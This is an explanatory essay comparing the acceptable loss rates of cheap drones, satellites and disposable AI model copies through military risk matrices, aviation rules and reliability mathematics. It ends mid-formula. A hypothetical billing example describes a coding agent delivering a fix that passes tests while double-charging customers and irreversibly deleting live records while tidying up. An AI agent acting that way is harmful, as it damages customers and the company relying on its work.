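# How cheap, disposable copies of an AI system change acceptable failure rates and safety design

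## What makes a copy disposable

The acceptable failure rate of a machine is how often its owner will tolerate it breaking down, crashing or not coming back. It depends a good deal on how serious each loss is. An army can carry on while losing far more than one small drone per hundred flights, a loss rate no airline could sustain with its aircraft. Cheap drones gave air forces a practical reason to ask how often a unit may fail when losing one hardly matters. AI models that carry out tasks by themselves have since raised the same question in software, where replacing a failed unit costs almost nothing.

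A unit's price determines only the cost of replacing it. The harm from a failure depends on what the unit was doing at the time and who could be hurt.

### Weights, copies, runs and fleets

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which were adjusted during training until the model did its job well. Training a leading model takes months and a great deal of money. Using it is much cheaper. An operator loads the weights onto a server and gives the model a task.

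A copy is one running instance of the model, started from the same weights as every other copy. A run is one copy's work on one task, from start to shutdown. A fleet is all the units of one kind that an operator has in use, whether AI copies, drones or ground robots.

A copy normally reads the weights without changing them, so little is lost when an operator shuts it down. The computing time already spent is gone, and so is any work the copy had not saved, but a new copy can start from the same file a moment later with the same abilities. If the old copy kept notes and saved its files as it went, the new one can pick up near where it stopped.

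Unfinished work needs some care. It is harmless if it is only in a draft, but shutting down a copy halfway through moving customer records from one database to another may leave the records split between the two, and a restart will not necessarily fix this.

### Disposable, attritable, survivable

Air forces have debated for years which aircraft they can accept losing, and their terms apply fairly well to copies of an AI system. The Royal Air Force's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* (2024) sorts uncrewed aircraft into three tiers. Disposable aircraft last for one mission or very few. Attritable aircraft (from "attrition") are expected to survive the mission, but the air force accepts some losses. Survivable aircraft are valuable enough that losing one would significantly affect how the service fights.

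The tiers are ordered by "value to Defence", which the Royal Air Force describes as part financial cost and part "exploitation cost", presumably what an enemy could gain from the wreck. An AI system spans the whole scale because a single run belongs in the disposable tier and the weights belong in the survivable one.

The middle term, attritable, has been hard to define in the United States. *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Milonas, Knight and Hundman, 2024) traces its first official use to a 1999 test report on the Predator drone. The Pentagon's testers called the Predator attritable, gave its price as under $3.5 million, and said that losing one over enemy territory would not compromise sensitive technology. Milonas and colleagues insist that attritable does not mean expendable, because nobody intends to lose the aircraft, though a commander may accept a higher rate of loss.

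The Air Force expects attritable aircraft to last anywhere from 1 to 100 uses, and the Pentagon had set no general service life or reduced reliability requirement for them.

There is no clear price cutoff for what counts as attritable either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the Air Force suggested in 2020 that an attritable aircraft could cost from $2 million to $20 million, while the Army has applied the word to small launched drones that cost roughly $501,000 each. The House tried to cap the price of attritable drone wingmen at $10 million, but the Air Force objected and the final law left the cap out.

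A House subcommittee acknowledged in May 2024 that the meaning of "attritable" varies by situation, but it still found the Pentagon's use of the term ambiguous (DiNardo, 2024, *DOD tasked with defining use of 'attritable UAS'*). The full committee then asked each service to define the term in dollars per unit, which seems a poor fit for a meaning that depends on the situation.

Two years later, in July 2026, Giordano and Bitterman wrote in *Addressing and Amending "Attritability" of Unmanned Vehicular Systems* that "attritable" still had no definition in statute, regulation or formal Pentagon policy. A draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, published in May 2026, would order a strategy for using "low-cost and attritable" cargo drones, including an evaluation of "acceptable loss rates", but it does not say what makes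 a drone attritable.

Some of the people closest to the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft have given up on the label. The Air Force is buying these jet-powered drones to fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 it chose two companies to produce them (Seck, 2026, *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*), and it wants 500 by 2032 (Harper, 2026, *USAFE boss shares 'vignettes' for CCA drone employment in Europe*). They are cheap only compared with a fighter, since the first batch could cost $30 million each (Tirpak, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus*).

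Maj. Gen. Scott Jobe, then the head of planning at the Air Force's Air Combat Command, called it a "common misconception" that the drone wingmen would be attritable. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Combat Command Planner*, he said the Air Force would design the aircraft for years of service, and commanders in the field would decide whether a task justified a one-way trip. In The War Zone's *'Affordable Mass' Concept Driving Air Force's New Advanced Drone Initiative* (2023), which quotes him more fully, Jobe said commanders would make that decision at the moment of combat and "not at the engineering level".

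Mark Gunzinger, who directed a study of how to sustain these drones in a Pacific war, avoided the word for much the same reason. The Strategist's *The big question over fighter-like drones* (2025) reports his view that willingness to lose an aircraft depends heavily on the scenario and only partly on the aircraft's design.

Whether a copy is disposable seems to depend on its job as well as its price. Harper reports that the commander of US Air Forces in Europe has two uses in mind for wingman aircraft: shooting down attack drones and cruise missiles in defence of NATO countries, and destroying an invader's air defences. The same aircraft at the same price could do both jobs, but in the first, a failed aircraft may well come down on the people it was there to protect.

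How disposable a copy is depends on the harm its failures can cause, as well as on what it costs to run. A copy that summarises old meeting notes is highly disposable. Another copy of the same model that has an administrator's password for a hospital's computers is much less so, because its failures are serious even though it costs the same per hour to run.

Still, Jobe's division of labour is a little too clean, because the commander decides which risks to run with a drone whose failure rate engineers have already largely fixed. Milonas and colleagues point out that engineers make a drone cheap enough to be attritable by changing its reliability, service life and maintenance, and they make those changes long before any commander sees the aircraft. Steve Fendley, who ran the drone business at the manufacturer Kratos, told The War Zone that nobody can design an airplane to be good for exactly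 five flights. Designers work to a cost, and they will give up two percent of some performance measure if that saves 20 percent on a part.

### Four kinds of loss

"Failure" can mean at least four things here, and most of the confusion about disposable machines comes from running them together:

- **Unit loss:** a single unit crashes, breaks or shuts down, and the operator pays to replace it.
- **Task loss:** the job does not get done, or gets done wrongly.
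- **Outside harm:** the failing unit damages people, property or systems other than itself.
- **Fleet loss:** all the units fail at once.

Either unit loss or task failure can easily occur without the other. The Strategist describes StormShroud, a small British propeller drone that flies ahead of an attack and jams enemy radar. The mission succeeds if the main force gets through, even if the enemy shoots down every drone. A drone mission can also fail without losses, as when every drone comes home but none of them found the target.

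An army might send a $35,000 drone, the price Giordano and Bitterman use for the American LUCAS attack drone, to photograph a bridge before a convoy crosses. If the drone drops into the river, the army loses $35,000 and the photograph, and how much the missing photograph matters depends on the convoy. If the drone falls on a passing car instead, the harm depends on who is in the car. If a bad software update grounds every drone of that type that morning, the spares are no help, however little they cost.

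A low price directly reduces only the first of these four losses. It can help with the task indirectly by making a second and third drone affordable, provided they do not fail for the same reason as the first.

Some invented numbers show how far this shifts the balance. Compare a $3.5 million aircraft with a $35,000 one, and suppose that each crashes on 5 flights in 100 and that 1 flight in 1,000 does $10 million of damage on the ground. Leave out the task and the fleet for now. The expected loss per flight is then:

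(chance of a crash × price of the unit) + (chance of outside harm × cost of that harm)

For the expensive aircraft this comes to $175,000 + $10,000, so outside harm is about 5 percent of the total. For the cheap one it is $1,750 + $10,000, and outside harm is about 85 percent.

If the owner then buys a hundred cheap drones for the price of the one expensive aircraft and flies them all, each round of flights costs $175,000 in crashed drones, the same as before, but the expected damage on the ground rises from $10,000 to $1 million. An owner who looks only at replacement costs would miss this increase.

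Price is at best a rough guide to danger, although some safety rules use a price threshold to set the loss rate they tolerate. A $35,000 drone would probably do less damage than a large aircraft because it is lighter. A drone of the same weight with a more expensive camera would hit the ground just as hard.

A coding agent, a copy of a model that writes and runs software with little supervision, fits the same pattern. Suppose a company asks one to fix a fault in its billing program. If the run crashes after forty minutes, somebody restarts it and the company loses forty minutes of computing time. But the agent may instead finish and deliver a repair that passes the tests and still charges some customers twice. The company could start another copy just as cheaply in this case, but it doesn't know that it needs to.

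Worse, the agent may delete the live billing records while tidying up. If there is no backup, the harm is irreversible, however quickly someone notices and shuts down the run. Lastly, the model may tend to write a particular security hole into billing code, in which case every copy the company has put to work on such code is liable to do the same. The run costs a few dollars in each of these cases, but that figure indicates the scale of the damage only in the first case.

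Giordano and Bitterman look beyond price and propose rating systems on twelve criteria, including supply chains, the risk of capture and the speed of software updates. They would call a loss acceptable when industry can replace the lost units as fast as combat uses them up. They still consider loss mostly from the owner's side, and the criterion closest to covering bystanders is "rules of engagement sensitivity". On replacement speed alone, copies of an AI model would count as some of the most attritable machines ever built, but replacing a copy would not bring back the lost billing records.

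### Where robots and AI copies part ways

The comparison between drones and copies applies to the loss of a unit, but not to how units fail or how quickly an operator can add more.

Robots wear out separately. Two drones from the same production line have different batteries and bearings and fly through different weather, so one can fail a year before the other. They may share a design flaw or a software bug, but many of their failures are independent.

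Copies of a model do not wear out as mechanical parts do, although the server running a copy can break down. A flaw in the model's weights is present in every copy, so replacing a copy that failed because of it brings in another with the same flaw. Engineers would call this a shared failure, in which many units fail from one cause. The copies may not all fail at the same moment, because two copies given the same task often produce different answers, either because their instructions differ or because text generation involves chance.

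Advocates of autonomous aircraft tend to count sameness as a strength. In an article from the US Air Force's Air University, Brown et al. set out the case for robot wingmen, which is that inexpensive aircraft can absorb risk through attrition and each robot will be as skilled as all the others. Uniform skill is a real advantage over human pilots, who take years to train and vary a good deal. But the robots also share any errors in their software. An AI fleet consists of little besides software, so its copies have nearly all their faults in common.

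Copies of an AI model can also be produced much faster than aircraft. An executive at General Atomics, one of the two companies building the drone wingmen, told the same 2023 panel as Jobe that 200 aircraft a year would be a considerable rate of production, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 takes five years to build, and a fault found in the first year has reached at most 200 aircraft. Slow production thus limits how many faulty aircraft can be in the air before someone notices the fault. An operator with enough processors can start thousands of copies of a model within minutes, and all of them may be at work before anyone has read the first one's output.

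## How safety rules set the tolerated loss rate for cheap craft

Aviation authorities have had to decide how much a crash matters when nobody is on board. Some of their rules loosen as the aircraft gets cheaper, while others depend only on who is underneath it. The US military's risk table is the clearest example of the first kind because its columns are partly defined in dollars.

### The risk matrix

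The table comes from MIL-STD-882E, the Defense Department's standard method for rating hazards in its equipment. The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020) adapts it for aircraft. Engineers take one hazard at a time, such as a fuel pump that may fail in flight, and work out what mishap it could cause.

The first step is to rate a mishap's severity by injury, environmental damage or cost, whichever is worst. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable somebody, or cost $10 million or more. It is critical from $1 million, marginal from $100,000 and negligible below that. The lower categories also have injury thresholds, so a mishap that could put three people in hospital is critical even if repairs cost little.

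Next the engineers estimate how often the mishap will happen, per flying hour or per flight. The two answers together give a risk level:

| Mishaps per 100,000 flying hours | Catastrophic (a death, or $10 million and up) | Critical ($1 million to $10 million) | Marginal ($100,000 to $1 million) | Negligible (under $100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| 10 to 100 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
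| 1 to 10 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| 0.1 to 1 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Under 0.1 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The risk level determines how far up the Air Force a hazard has to go before anyone may accept it. For a Low or Medium risk, engineers need only record the hazard and their reasons for the rating. A High risk has to go through the Air Force's chief of safety, among others. The matrix sets no maximum loss rate, because a senior enough officer can accept a High risk. A low price mostly makes that approval easier to get.

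Suppose a bad fuel pump brings down one type of aircraft twice in every 100,000 flying hours, and nobody is ever hurt. Although the pump is equally unreliable in each case, the hazard is rated High on a $30 million aircraft, Serious on a $5 million aircraft, Medium on a $500,000 drone, and Low on a $50,000 drone.

The risk rating in the cheapest column never gets worse than Medium. The $35,000 drone in the earlier example crashed on 5 flights in 100, or 5,000 per 100,000. That rate is fifty times the threshold for the worst frequency band, but on price alone the drone is still a Medium risk.

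The U.S. Air Force used to be much stricter. Its *Risk Identification and Acceptance for Airworthiness Determinations* (2011) counted the loss of any aircraft as catastrophic, whatever the aircraft cost. The $50,000 drone with the bad pump would have been a High risk in 2011, but by 2020 it was a Low one.

A programme needs formal approval to use different severity bands, according to a briefing on the standard for NDIA, a US defence industry association. The standard has changed little in the meantime. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD 882E System Safety* dates the current text to September 2023. A technical working group had listed 62 gaps in it by 2024, and DeLuca (2024) described a plan for the Air Force to draft a successor, MIL-STD-882F, if the services approved one.

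The ratings depend on predicted loss rates, but the U.S. Air Force warned in its 2011 bulletin that mature aircraft can be expected to crash about ten times as often as their designers predict. If the pump's true rate is 20 losses per 100,000 hours rather than 2, the $5 million aircraft moves up to High, the $500,000 drone to Serious and the $50,000 drone to Medium.

The unit used to count losses can also change a drone's risk rating. The Air Force encourages crewed programmes to count mishaps per flight, which is more cautious when flights last longer than an hour, but it lets long-endurance drones count them per hour. For a $500,000 drone model that flies 20 hours at a time, 2 losses per 100,000 hours equals 40 per 100,000 flights, which raises its rating from Medium to Serious.

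Rating hazards one at a time can also understate the total risk. Suppose a $5 million aircraft has ten separate faults, each causing 0.9 losses per 100,000 hours. Each fault is rated Medium, but together they destroy 9 aircraft per 100,000 hours, which would be rated Serious if a single fault caused it.

### When a crash could kill

The reasoning above assumes that the aircraft hits nobody when it crashes. A mishap that could kill someone is classed as catastrophic whatever the aircraft costs, so the crash of a $50,000 drone flying over people is in the same severity category as the loss of a $30 million aircraft. The Air Force tells its engineers to consider everyone exposed to the hazard, including "uninvolved parties".

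The risk level then depends on how often the drone would kill somebody, which may be much less often than it crashes. Over a packed stadium, nearly every crash might be fatal, so the rate would stay at about 2 per 100,000 hours and the pump would be a High risk. Over farmland, perhaps one crash in a hundred would kill somebody, which lowers the rate to 0.02 deaths per 100,000 hours, a Medium risk. No rate, however small, brings the risk back to Low while a death is still possible, because the catastrophic column has no Low entry.

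The same pump therefore has a Low rating for the lost drone and a Medium or High one for the person underneath, and approval depends on the worse rating. The logic of this military table carries over fairly easily to AI models, although it wasn't written for them. The coding agent in the billing example would be in the lowest-cost column based on its replacement cost, but in the highest-cost column if it could destroy $10 million worth of records.

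### Thinner margins

In a footnote to the 2020 bulletin, the U.S. Air Force rules out using the process to influence design requirements, so a Low rating does not justify designing an aircraft to a lower standard. Those requirements come from a separate handbook of airworthiness criteria. The matrix is used to judge the remaining risk in an aircraft that does not meet those criteria or has developed a fault.

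Designers get only a small allowance for expendable craft. They normally make an airframe strong enough to carry 1.5 times the greatest load they expect in service. The extra strength covers weak material, calculation errors, uneven workmanship and pilots who maneuver too hard. In the 1950s the Air Force, Navy and Army settled on 1.25 for guided missiles. A missile wing expected to carry at most 10,000 pounds therefore has to withstand 12,500 pounds instead of 15,000.

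The missile gets the lower factor only in free flight, once it is clear of its launcher. The factor stays at 1.5 while crews are handling the missile or an aircraft is carrying or launching it. According to the services' later design guide, this is because a structural failure at that stage could injure people or damage the launch equipment. The services accepted a weaker missile only where its breaking up would destroy little besides the missile.

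The same guide gave 1.25 as the usual figure for all unmanned aircraft, which started an argument over whether drones could use the missile's lower factor. The U.S. Air Force's *Factor of Uncertainty for Unmanned Air Vehicles (UAV)* (2004) called this figure an apparent misreading of the missile rule, which might at most extend to expendable drones. The drones the Air Force was then buying were supposed to last for years and carried payloads too expensive to throw away. The paper kept the factor of 1.5 for those drones and linked it to a less than 1 in 10 million chance of losing the aircraft to structural failure.

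A designer could still depart from the standard rules by analysing the whole aircraft and showing how likely its structure was to fail. The Air Force wanted "substantial statistical data" for this, which would be hard for the maker of a cheap drone to supply.

### When the tests cost more than the drone

Testing an aircraft's reliability is expensive because it takes many hours of flight. If an aircraft flies *n* hours without a crash, and the chance of a crash is the same in every hour, its owner can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Showing that a drone crashes less than once in 10,000 hours therefore takes roughly 30,000 hours without a crash.

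If each test hour costs $500, the tests cost $15 million, enough to buy 300 more drones at $50,000 each. If the accompanying engineering work cuts the crash rate from 2 per 10,000 hours to 1, a fleet of 100 drones, each flying 1,000 hours, would lose 10 fewer drones and save $500,000. On those figures, the owner should skip the tests and buy spares, as long as the only loss is the drone.

The U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Airworthiness (AW)* (2020) accepts a milder version of this argument. It sorts drones into five groups by weight and says the three lightest groups can go through a less demanding assessment, acknowledging that producing design or test data to prove they comply with aviation standards may not be "practical or cost-effective". The assessment gives each drone a single overall risk level, which cannot be lower than the risk level of its worst hazard.

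Drones in the two heaviest groups normally go through the full process. They qualify for the lighter one only if a replacement costs less than $1 million and the approval is limited to flight testing. The $1 million limit is the top of the marginal band in the risk matrix. Before such a drone goes to combat, the Air Force's technical airworthiness authority decides whether it needs further assessment.

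The limit to flight tests seems sensible for drones this heavy, but a rule based only on price would ignore the size of the fleet. With 10,000 drones instead of 100, the same $15 million of testing would prevent 1,000 crashes and save $50 million. The owner would then have good reason to test the design thoroughly, even though each drone is as cheap as before. The case for thorough testing is even stronger for an AI model, because tests of one set of weights can inform the use of every copy.

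Some aircraft are so expendable that these rules don't apply to them. The Air Force treats an aircraft designed not to return as a guided munition, which its drone bulletin does not cover.

### Starting from the people on the ground

Other regulators begin with the harm they want to prevent and work backwards to a crash rate. Ducci, Senatore and Marangoni (2023), in *MIL-UAS-SPECIFIC*, drafted a method of this sort for the European Defence Agency, which coordinates military projects among EU countries. Each country first sets the highest acceptable chance of killing someone per flying hour. The draft suggests one in a million, to match civil light aviation, although a country may choose a looser figure. The tolerated crash rate follows from that:

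tolerated crashes per hour = target deaths per hour ÷ (people per square kilometre × debris area in square kilometres)

The formula divides by the number of people a crash is expected to hit. If buildings would shelter some of them, or a parachute would soften the impact, the drone is allowed to crash more often. If nothing softens the impact, the method counts everyone hit as killed.

Take a drone that would scatter debris over 100 square metres, or 0.0001 square kilometres:

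| Ground below | People per square kilometre | Tolerated crashes per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Near-empty land | 1 | 1,000 |
| Countryside | 100 | 10 |
| City | 5,000 | 0.2 |

The same drone may crash 5,000 times as often over near-empty land as over the city. Its price plays no part in the calculation.

Ducci and colleagues intend the method only for flights where the tolerated rate is at least 10 crashes per 100,000 hours, or one per 10,000. The countryside flight just qualifies, but the city flight would need a fully certified drone. Ducci and colleagues say this matches European civil practice, where the aviation regulator recommends a design check for operations that may go out of control once in 1,000 or once in 10,000 hours, and full certification for riskier operations that need a lower rate.

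The other half of the method, estimating how often a particular drone will crash, is less reliable. Assessors score the drone from 0 to 100 on a checklist of design and manufacturing questions. A score of 0 means one crash in 10 hours, and 100 means one in 10,000 hours. The curve between them is based on expert judgment and the known target failure rates of two drone models. A drone's target rate may differ a good deal from its actual crash rate.

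The US Federal Aviation Administration prefers to assess drones through flight tests. The Federal Register published its 2022 criteria for the Wingcopter 198 US, a 53-pound delivery drone. The maker must complete a set number of test flight hours without any failure that makes the drone lose control, leave the permitted area or end its flight early. Even a safe parachute landing counts as a failure if it is unplanned and outside the recovery zone.

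Several commenters wanted a looser standard. One asked what percentage of failures would be acceptable, and the agency answered that no percentage would be. A trade group, the Small UAV Coalition, asked that one failure not automatically restart the count of successful hours if the maker had found and fixed the cause. The agency kept its requirement for a run of successful hours but left the details of how a maker shows compliance to a separate process. Another commenter proposed treating a part as essential only if its failure endangered outsiders. The agency refused because the same part would then be essential on one route and not on another.

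Where the drone flies affects how many hours it must pass. A drone that sprays crops in the countryside needs fewer hours than one that delivers parcels in a city. The agency first planned to tie the hours to population density, but dropped the idea because density is based on where people live, which can differ from where they are when the drone passes over. A drone following a park through a dense city may fly over hardly anyone, and an industrial district with few residents can be full of workers at midday.

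The agency waived a bird-strike test, partly because a collision would have less serious consequences with no crew aboard. One pilot may supervise up to 20 of these drones, and the maker has to run its tests at the highest ratio of drones to pilots it wants to use. The approval of a single design therefore covers at least some of the problems of running a fleet.

### From one aircraft to the whole fleet

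A limit on deaths per flying hour doesn't cap total deaths, because a fleet of any size can meet it. Suppose each drone flies 1,000 hours and just meets a target of one death per million hours. Ten drones would then cause 0.01 expected deaths, 1,000 drones would cause one, and 100,000 would cause 100.

The U.S. Air Force's 2020 bulletin addresses this with a separate calculation of "projected losses", which multiplies the hours to be flown by the mishap rate and the cost of each mishap. Its example is a fault that destroys one aircraft per 100,000 flying hours. A 100-hour test programme has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing an aircraft to this fault, while a fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year would lose one a year on average. The fault has the same rating in both cases, but the officer who accepts the risk sees the projected losses alongside the rating. The Air Force wants the projection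 to include losses imposed on outsiders as well as its own.

Quickly replacing failed units keeps the total number of failures rising. Without spares, each failure leaves one fewer part that can fail later, and engineers can count how much of the stock will eventually be lost. With spares, the number of parts at risk doesn't shrink. The Air Force expects the two ways of counting to give similar results for aircraft parts, but the results would diverge for a drone that crashes several times a year and is replaced by the next morning.

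The 2011 bulletin went further by making the limit depend on fleet size. The U.S. Air Force wanted less than one expected catastrophe from a remote hazard over the fleet's entire life. To get the hourly limit, engineers multiplied the number of aircraft by the service life of each and took the inverse. For 1,000 drones that each last 1,000 hours, the limit is one catastrophe per million hours. For 100,000 such drones, it is one per 100 million hours, so each drone has to be a hundred times safer.

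This standard is a much better fit for cheap machines that an operator buys in bulk, but it's hard to prove that a fleet meets it. By the 3/*n* rule, showing a rate of one catastrophe per 100 million hours takes 300 million hours without one, but the fleet will fly only 100 million hours in its life. A fleet of any size would need about three lifetimes to prove that it meets the standard. Flight tests alone therefore can't prove it beforehand, so designers have to rely on analysis or on limiting the damage any one crash can do.

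### Satellites

Regulators have debated limits for single units and whole fleets most openly in the case of satellites. Companies now launch constellations of hundreds or thousands, and any satellite that fails in orbit can endanger other operators' satellites. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial satellites in the United States, updated its debris rules in 2020 and asked for comments on further questions, including collision risk for systems with many satellites (Federal Register, 2020).

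In that round, the FCC set a separate disposal reliability goal of 0.99 for large systems, meaning that at least 99 in 100 satellites should safely leave their working orbits at the end of their lives. Operators objected to parts of the new rules, and Telesat, a Canadian satellite company, joined one petition solely over the disclosure requirement attached to the 0.99 goal (FCC, 2024). The commission clarified when the goal applies but declined to change its rules, and said it would keep judging each application on its facts, according to *FCC Doubles Down on Case-by-Case Approach to Orbital Debris Mitigation Plan Review*.

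A disposal success goal of 0.99 is strict for a single satellite, but it still leaves 50 failed disposals in a constellation of 5,000. In May 2024, Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chairwoman, proposed also requiring each satellite's chance of accidental explosion to be below 1 in 1,000 (Melero, 2024). At exactly that limit, the same constellation would average five explosions.

A cap on the whole constellation would control these totals directly, but it would hold a satellite in a fleet of 5,000 to a far stricter standard than an identical one in a fleet of 50. Two companies with 2,500 satellites each would face looser limits than one company with 5,000, although the danger to everyone else would be about the same. An operator might therefore split its fleet between licences. The 0.99 goal is a compromise because it applies to each satellite, but only in large systems.

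In July 2026 the FCC replaced the rulebook for satellite licences. Its *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) carries over most of the operating rules with little or no change. The clearest per-satellite figure in it is the size at which the FCC presumes that others can track a satellite, which is at least 10 centimetres in the smallest dimension. NASA objected that this is too small above 2,000 kilometres, and the FCC has proposed one metre for those higher orbits.

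The same order makes the total number of failed disposals harder to estimate from the licence. Most licences now run for 20 years by default, and an operator of a low-orbit constellation may replace satellites up to the authorised number without new approval, unless the change is major. The FCC notes that satellites generally last much less than 20 years. If each lasts five, a licence for 5,000 satellites covers 20,000 over its term. At 0.99 reliability, 200 disposals would fail over that term, compared with 50 if the satellites were never replaced.

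NASA would prefer satellites to stay able to avoid collisions during descent. The FCC is now asking whether to require this of every satellite system or only of constellations above a certain size.

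## When large numbers make up for unreliable units

An owner who skips testing and buys spare drones relies on enough of them working. Engineers can estimate the probability that enough will work with reliability theory, which predicts how often a system fails from how often its parts fail. That probability depends on whether the task needs one unit to succeed, several to work at once, or none to cause a serious accident.

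All the calculations below assume that units fail independently, meaning that one unit's failure doesn't change the others' chances of failing. This assumption fits parts that wear out, such as bearings, better than it fits units that share software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI agents built on the same model may fail together. If they do, extra copies help less than these formulas suggest.

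### One success is enough

Suppose each unit succeeds with chance *r* and so fails with chance 1 − *r*. The chance that all *N* units fail is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *N* times. In every other case at least one succeeds:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*

Turner's *Low-cost launch and orbital depots* gives an example using Aquarius, a proposed rocket for carrying fuel and other supplies into orbit. If an owner builds three copies of a small satellite and launches each on its own Aquarius, the probability that at least one arrives is 96 percent when the rocket is 67 percent reliable, and 99 percent when it is 80 percent reliable.

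The designers of the Aquarius rocket accepted lower reliability to make delivery as cheap as possible. Astronauts and valuable cargo would travel on other rockets. Aquarius would carry supplies to an orbital depot well before anyone needed them, so a failed launch would mean losing a cheap load and some time.

Some of the units can stay off until they are needed. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a space probe whose computer has a 45 percent chance of lasting two years. With a second computer running alongside it, the chance that at least one survives is about 70 percent. If the second stays off until the first fails, the chance of having a working computer after two years rises to 81 percent, because NIST's model assumes a computer can't fail while it is off. An AI copy makes a very good standby, since the operator pays almost nothing for it until the previous run has failed.

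Someone still has to tell which attempt succeeded. That is easy with three satellites, but a company that gets three different repairs for its billing program has to work out which one is right.

### Eight out of ten

Some tasks need several units working together. If at least *k* of the *N* units must work, the chance of success is the chance that exactly *k* work, plus the chance that exactly *k* + 1 work, and so on up to all *N*:

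chance of at least *k* successes = sum over *i* from *k* to *N* of C(*N*, *i*) × *r*^*i* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − *i*)

Here C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* units out of *N*. Suppose a search needs eight working drones, and each drone is 90 percent reliable. If the owner sends ten, the chance that exactly eight work is 19.4 percent, exactly nine 38.7 percent and all ten 34.9 percent, so the chance that at least eight work is 93 percent.

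| Drones sent | Chance that at least eight work |
|---|---|
| 8 | 43% |
| 9 | 77% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 11 | 98% |
| 12 | 99.6% |

The owner could also use more drones that are less reliable. Fifteen drones that are 70 percent reliable give a 95 percent chance that at least eight work, slightly better than ten drones that are 90 percent reliable. The larger fleet is therefore the better choice if its drones each cost less than two-thirds as much.

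A larger fleet can also be less likely to succeed. If a task needs 80 percent of the fleet and each drone is 90 percent reliable, a fleet of ten succeeds 93 percent of the time and a fleet of 100 succeeds more than 99.9 percent of the time. If each drone is only 70 percent reliable, the fleet of ten succeeds 38 percent of the time and the fleet of 100 less than 2 percent. As a fleet grows, the share of drones that work tends to get closer to the reliability of each drone, so a large fleet will probably fail if that reliability is below the share the task needs.

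Researchers who test AI agents use two scores that match the extremes of this formula. According to *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of agent costs, pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* runs succeeds, while pass^k requires all *k* to succeed. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time scores almost 100 percent on pass@8 but 43 percent on pass^8. Pass@k suits an operator who can check the results and keep the best one, but an operator who acts on every run needs pass^k.

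### No serious accident in any run

Now let *p* be the chance that a single run does serious outside harm. The chance that *N* runs all avoid it is:

chance of no serious harm = (1 − *p*)^*N*

If a harm has a small chance *p* of happening in each run, the chance that it never happens in *N* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to *e*^(−*pN*). When *p* is one in a million, the chance that the harm happens at least once is 1 percent in 10,000 runs, about 10 percent in 100,000, 63 percent in a million and 95 percent in three million.

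The Air Force's 2011 limit of less than one expected catastrophe over a fleet's life is looser than it may sound, because a fleet right at that limit would still have a 63 percent chance of at least one.

An extra copy usually adds less to the chance of success than the one before it, but it adds about as much risk. Suppose each copy has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem and a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing serious harm:

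| Copies run | At least one success | At least one serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1% |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 2% |

If a solution is worth $100,000 and a run costs $5, an operator who ignores harm to others should start 14 copies at once. The fourteenth adds about $6 in expected value, and a fifteenth would add only about $3. If the serious harm would cost $10 million, each run also carries $10,000 of expected harm, and an operator who counts that harm should start only three. Running copies one at a time and stopping at the first success would take two runs on average, which lowers both the average cost and the expected harm.

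### How reliable should each unit be?

If each attempt succeeds with probability *r* and costs *c*, an operator who can keep trying needs 1/*r* attempts per success on average, at an average cost of *c*/*r*. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) used this formula to compare ten AI models from 2024 and early 2025, with a human expert taking over wherever that was cheaper.

On two-digit addition, the small model Llama-3.1-8B cost about 400 times less per correct answer than o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. On problems from a hard mathematics competition, the reasoning model o3-mini cost an average of about $2 per problem, compared with $15 for Llama-3.1-8B. If a model cannot solve a problem, its cost per correct answer is infinite, however cheap each attempt is.

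In the formula, a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, which seems reasonable for AI agents. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* cites a benchmark in which failed or timed-out runs could cost as much as successful ones. If someone has to check each attempt, *c* should also include the cost of checking, which may well exceed the cost of running a copy if that is only a few dollars.

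A more reliable unit is worth buying if its price rises by a smaller percentage than its success rate. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes an agent that stops to reflect when it is unsure. On one benchmark, reflection made runs about 1.4 times as expensive but raised the success rate by about 20 percent. If that means 20 percentage points, reflection lowers the cost per success only where the agent succeeded less than half the time without it.

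Reliability usually gets more expensive as it approaches 100 percent. Suppose a drone costs $8,000 plus $1,000 divided by its chance of failure, so halving that chance doubles the second part of the price. The last column adds $72,000 per failure for expected harm to others, for example if each failed drone has a 0.72 percent chance of doing $10 million of damage.

| Reliability | Price per drone | Cost per success | Cost per success, with outside harm |
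|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10,000 | $20,000 | $92,000 |
| 75% | $12,000 | **$16,000** | $40,000 |
| 90% | $18,000 | $20,000 | **$28,000** |
| 95% | $28,000 | $29,500 | $33,300 |
| 99% | $108,000 | $109,100 | $109,800 |

If only the drone is at stake, the best choice is one that is 75 percent reliable. It succeeds half again as often as a drone that is 50 percent reliable and costs only a fifth more. Raising reliability from 75 to 90 percent increases the success rate by a fifth but the price by half, which is a bad deal unless failures also hurt other people.

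The general rule takes a little calculus. Write *c*(*r*) for the price of a unit with reliability *r*, *c*′(*r*) for how fast that price rises, and *H* for the expected outside harm per failure. The cost per success is then:

[*c*(*r*) + (1 − *r*) × *H*] ÷ *r*

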